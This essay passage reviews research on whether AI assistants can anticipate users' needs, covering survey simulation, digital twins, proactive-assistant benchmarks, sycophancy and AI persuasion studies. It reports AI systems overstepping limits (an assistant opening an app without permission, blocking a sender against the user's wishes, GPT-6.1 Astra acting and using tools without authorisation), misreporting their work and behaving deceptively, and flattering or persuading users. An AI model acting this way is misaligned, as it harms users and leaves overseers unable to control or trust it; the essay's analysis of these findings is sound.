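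The laptop model also predicted what share of each group would choose each option. For its predictions on unseen questions to be exactly right, about 4.5 per cent of respondents would have had to change their answer. Much of this accuracy came from matching national opinion, since using the national figure for every group would have left an error of only 5.6 per cent.

Averages are easy to predict because individual errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people rate their trust in the government from 0 to 100, and a model's prediction for each person is typically off by 20 points, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is 20 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.6 points. A pollster could therefore use the model to estimate average trust very accurately, even though it would be nearly useless for finding out what a particular person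 thinks.

In the five psychology experiments, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the simulated and real effects, so the model largely predicted which effects would be bigger. But the simulated effects were typically about five times too large, and errors in the same direction do not cancel out. A researcher who used the simulated effects to plan a study would recruit far too few people. Five experiments are also too few to show how well the simulations would work elsewhere.

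The weakness at the individual level is clearest in work on "digital twins", simulations of particular people. The *Twin-2K-500* (2025) dataset contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, plenty for building such twins. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng, Toubia and colleagues, compared people with their twins in 19 studies. The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the real people.

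Both figures can be true because the accuracy score measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer. If almost everyone rates a film 7 or 8 out of 10, a twin that always predicts 7 will almost always be close, even with no information about anyone's taste. Correlation measures how well the predictions track which people liked the film more, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people. Twins based on demographics alone were just as accurate, but including people's detailed answers improved the correlation.

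Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because they used a newer model and partly because their questions were different. The General Social Survey covers subjects on which people tend to have settled views, such as religion and family. Peng and colleagues included material their participants had never seen before, and people may not have a preference about something unfamiliar until someone asks.

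A supermarket can use a group forecast to decide how much cola to stock, but it needs an individual forecast to notice that one customer's thirst comes from diabetes.

### Predicting how people's lives will turn out

Anticipating needs often requires predicting what will happen to someone, which is harder than predicting their opinions. The best test so far is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 American families, covering a child's birth to age nine. They then asked them to predict six outcomes for the same families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it was short of money for basic needs. 160 teams submitted predictions.

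The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best score was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11 per cent smaller than when predicting the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3 per cent smaller. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

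Today's AI systems might do better, because the teams worked before modern language models existed. But the teams made similar predictions using very different methods, which suggests that the main limit was the data. For example, a record of a child's first nine years can't show that the family's landlord will decide to sell the house five years later. An assistant in constant contact with the family would have an easier task than the teams did, because it would learn about the sale when it happened, but it still couldn't warn the family before there was any sign of a sale.

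### Assistants that act without being asked

An assistant that acts unasked has to judge both whether someone needs help and what they need. *Proactive Agent* (2024) introduced ProactiveBench, which tests both on 233 events from real users. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 98 per cent of the needs, but 52 per cent of its offers were false alarms. Most of the other models also tended to offer help when nobody needed it. The researchers trained two small models for the task, but about half of those models' offers were still unwanted.

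False alarms are hard to avoid because people need no help most of the time. Suppose an assistant considers interrupting its user 100 times a day, and the user needs help on five of those occasions. If the assistant catches all five and wrongly interrupts on a tenth of the other 95, about two-thirds of its interruptions are unwanted.

Missed needs are the bigger problem when an assistant has to discover unstated preferences. UserBench (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated travellers who reveal what they want gradually and indirectly. On average, the models' answers satisfied all of a traveller's wishes only 20 per cent of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by asking. PROBE (Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) hides a problem among someone's documents and tests whether an assistant can find it and choose the right response.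 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 shared the best score, 40 per cent. Both models are more than a year old, so current systems may well do better.

Researchers have since built more demanding tests. *HALO* (2026) lists several that examine timing, users' trust or needs that persist from one session to the next. It can be difficult to decide which needs an assistant should have foreseen. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) addresses this with 200 scenarios from 40 fields. Each scenario contains a sequence of needs and marks those that become predictable after earlier ones. For example, someone who has asked which visa to apply for will probably want to know which documents to bring. *ProactBench* (2026) varies the user's communication style and also tests whether an assistant offers something useful after finishing a task.

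*KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants on a phone, gives examples of failed anticipation. One assistant should have started an elderly user's morning weather routine but did nothing. Another wrongly assumed that the user wanted to shop and opened a shopping app without permission. A third asked the user to confirm an action involving a message, and the user clearly refused. The assistant then judged the message to be spam and blocked the sender. More information about the user would not have helped the third assistant, because the user had just told it what they wanted.

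A predictive assistant can be useful even when people reject most of its suggestions, if the bad ones are easy to dismiss. GitHub Copilot suggests code while programmers type, and they can dismiss a suggestion by carrying on typing. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards reported in *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) that Copilot's users, almost a million people, accepted nearly 30 per cent of its suggestions.

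False alarms do much more harm in a hospital. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 stays at one American hospital system, the program missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and 88 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Like the man with undiagnosed diabetes, the patients with sepsis had a serious need that they might not have known about. The figures show that access to medical records does not guarantee useful warnings, but the program was much simpler than today's AI systems, so they do not show what current systems could achieve.

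### Pleasing people and serving them

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of another training signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the update seemed to satisfy the immediate preferences of users who tried it, and OpenAI went ahead.

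Later experiments found the same conflict between what people like and what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated those replies as better and trusted the chatbot more.

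A friendlier tone can cause similar problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

Developers can reduce flattery once they measure it. OpenAI reported that flattering replies on its own test fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent with GPT-5. But users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering chatbot, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave some flattery in.

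### Persuasion for someone else's purposes

Flattery gives people something they enjoy, but an AI system can also move people towards a goal that someone else has chosen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more.

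In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

The evidence suggests that the AI systems were more persuasive than expert debaters because they wrote more and faster, rather than because they understood people better. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds.

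Studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them much more persuasive. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation. AI systems can apparently persuade people without modelling each of them in detail. A better model of a person might make a system more persuasive, but would not make it work for that person's benefit.

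People also cannot rely on spotting falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. However, among participants who took a later survey, the AI systems' advantage over the neutral chat fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This decline is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an assistant that someone talks to every day.

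### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a request

More capable systems are not always more reliable at doing what their users want. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it judged the model not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. But it could continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

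OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, but GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version was more capable but worse at staying within its limits, reversing the earlier improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, also had mixed results. It followed the instructions in 78.1 per cent of particularly difficult prompts, compared with 62.5 per cent for GPT-6, according to company figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. But Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its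 work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

Digital Trends reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is harder when an assistant acts before being asked, because there is no request to define what it may do. If an assistant books a blood test for the thirsty man without asking, it has met his need but may have exceeded its authority. It could suggest the test instead, but he might ignore the suggestion, especially if most of its earlier ones had been false alarms.
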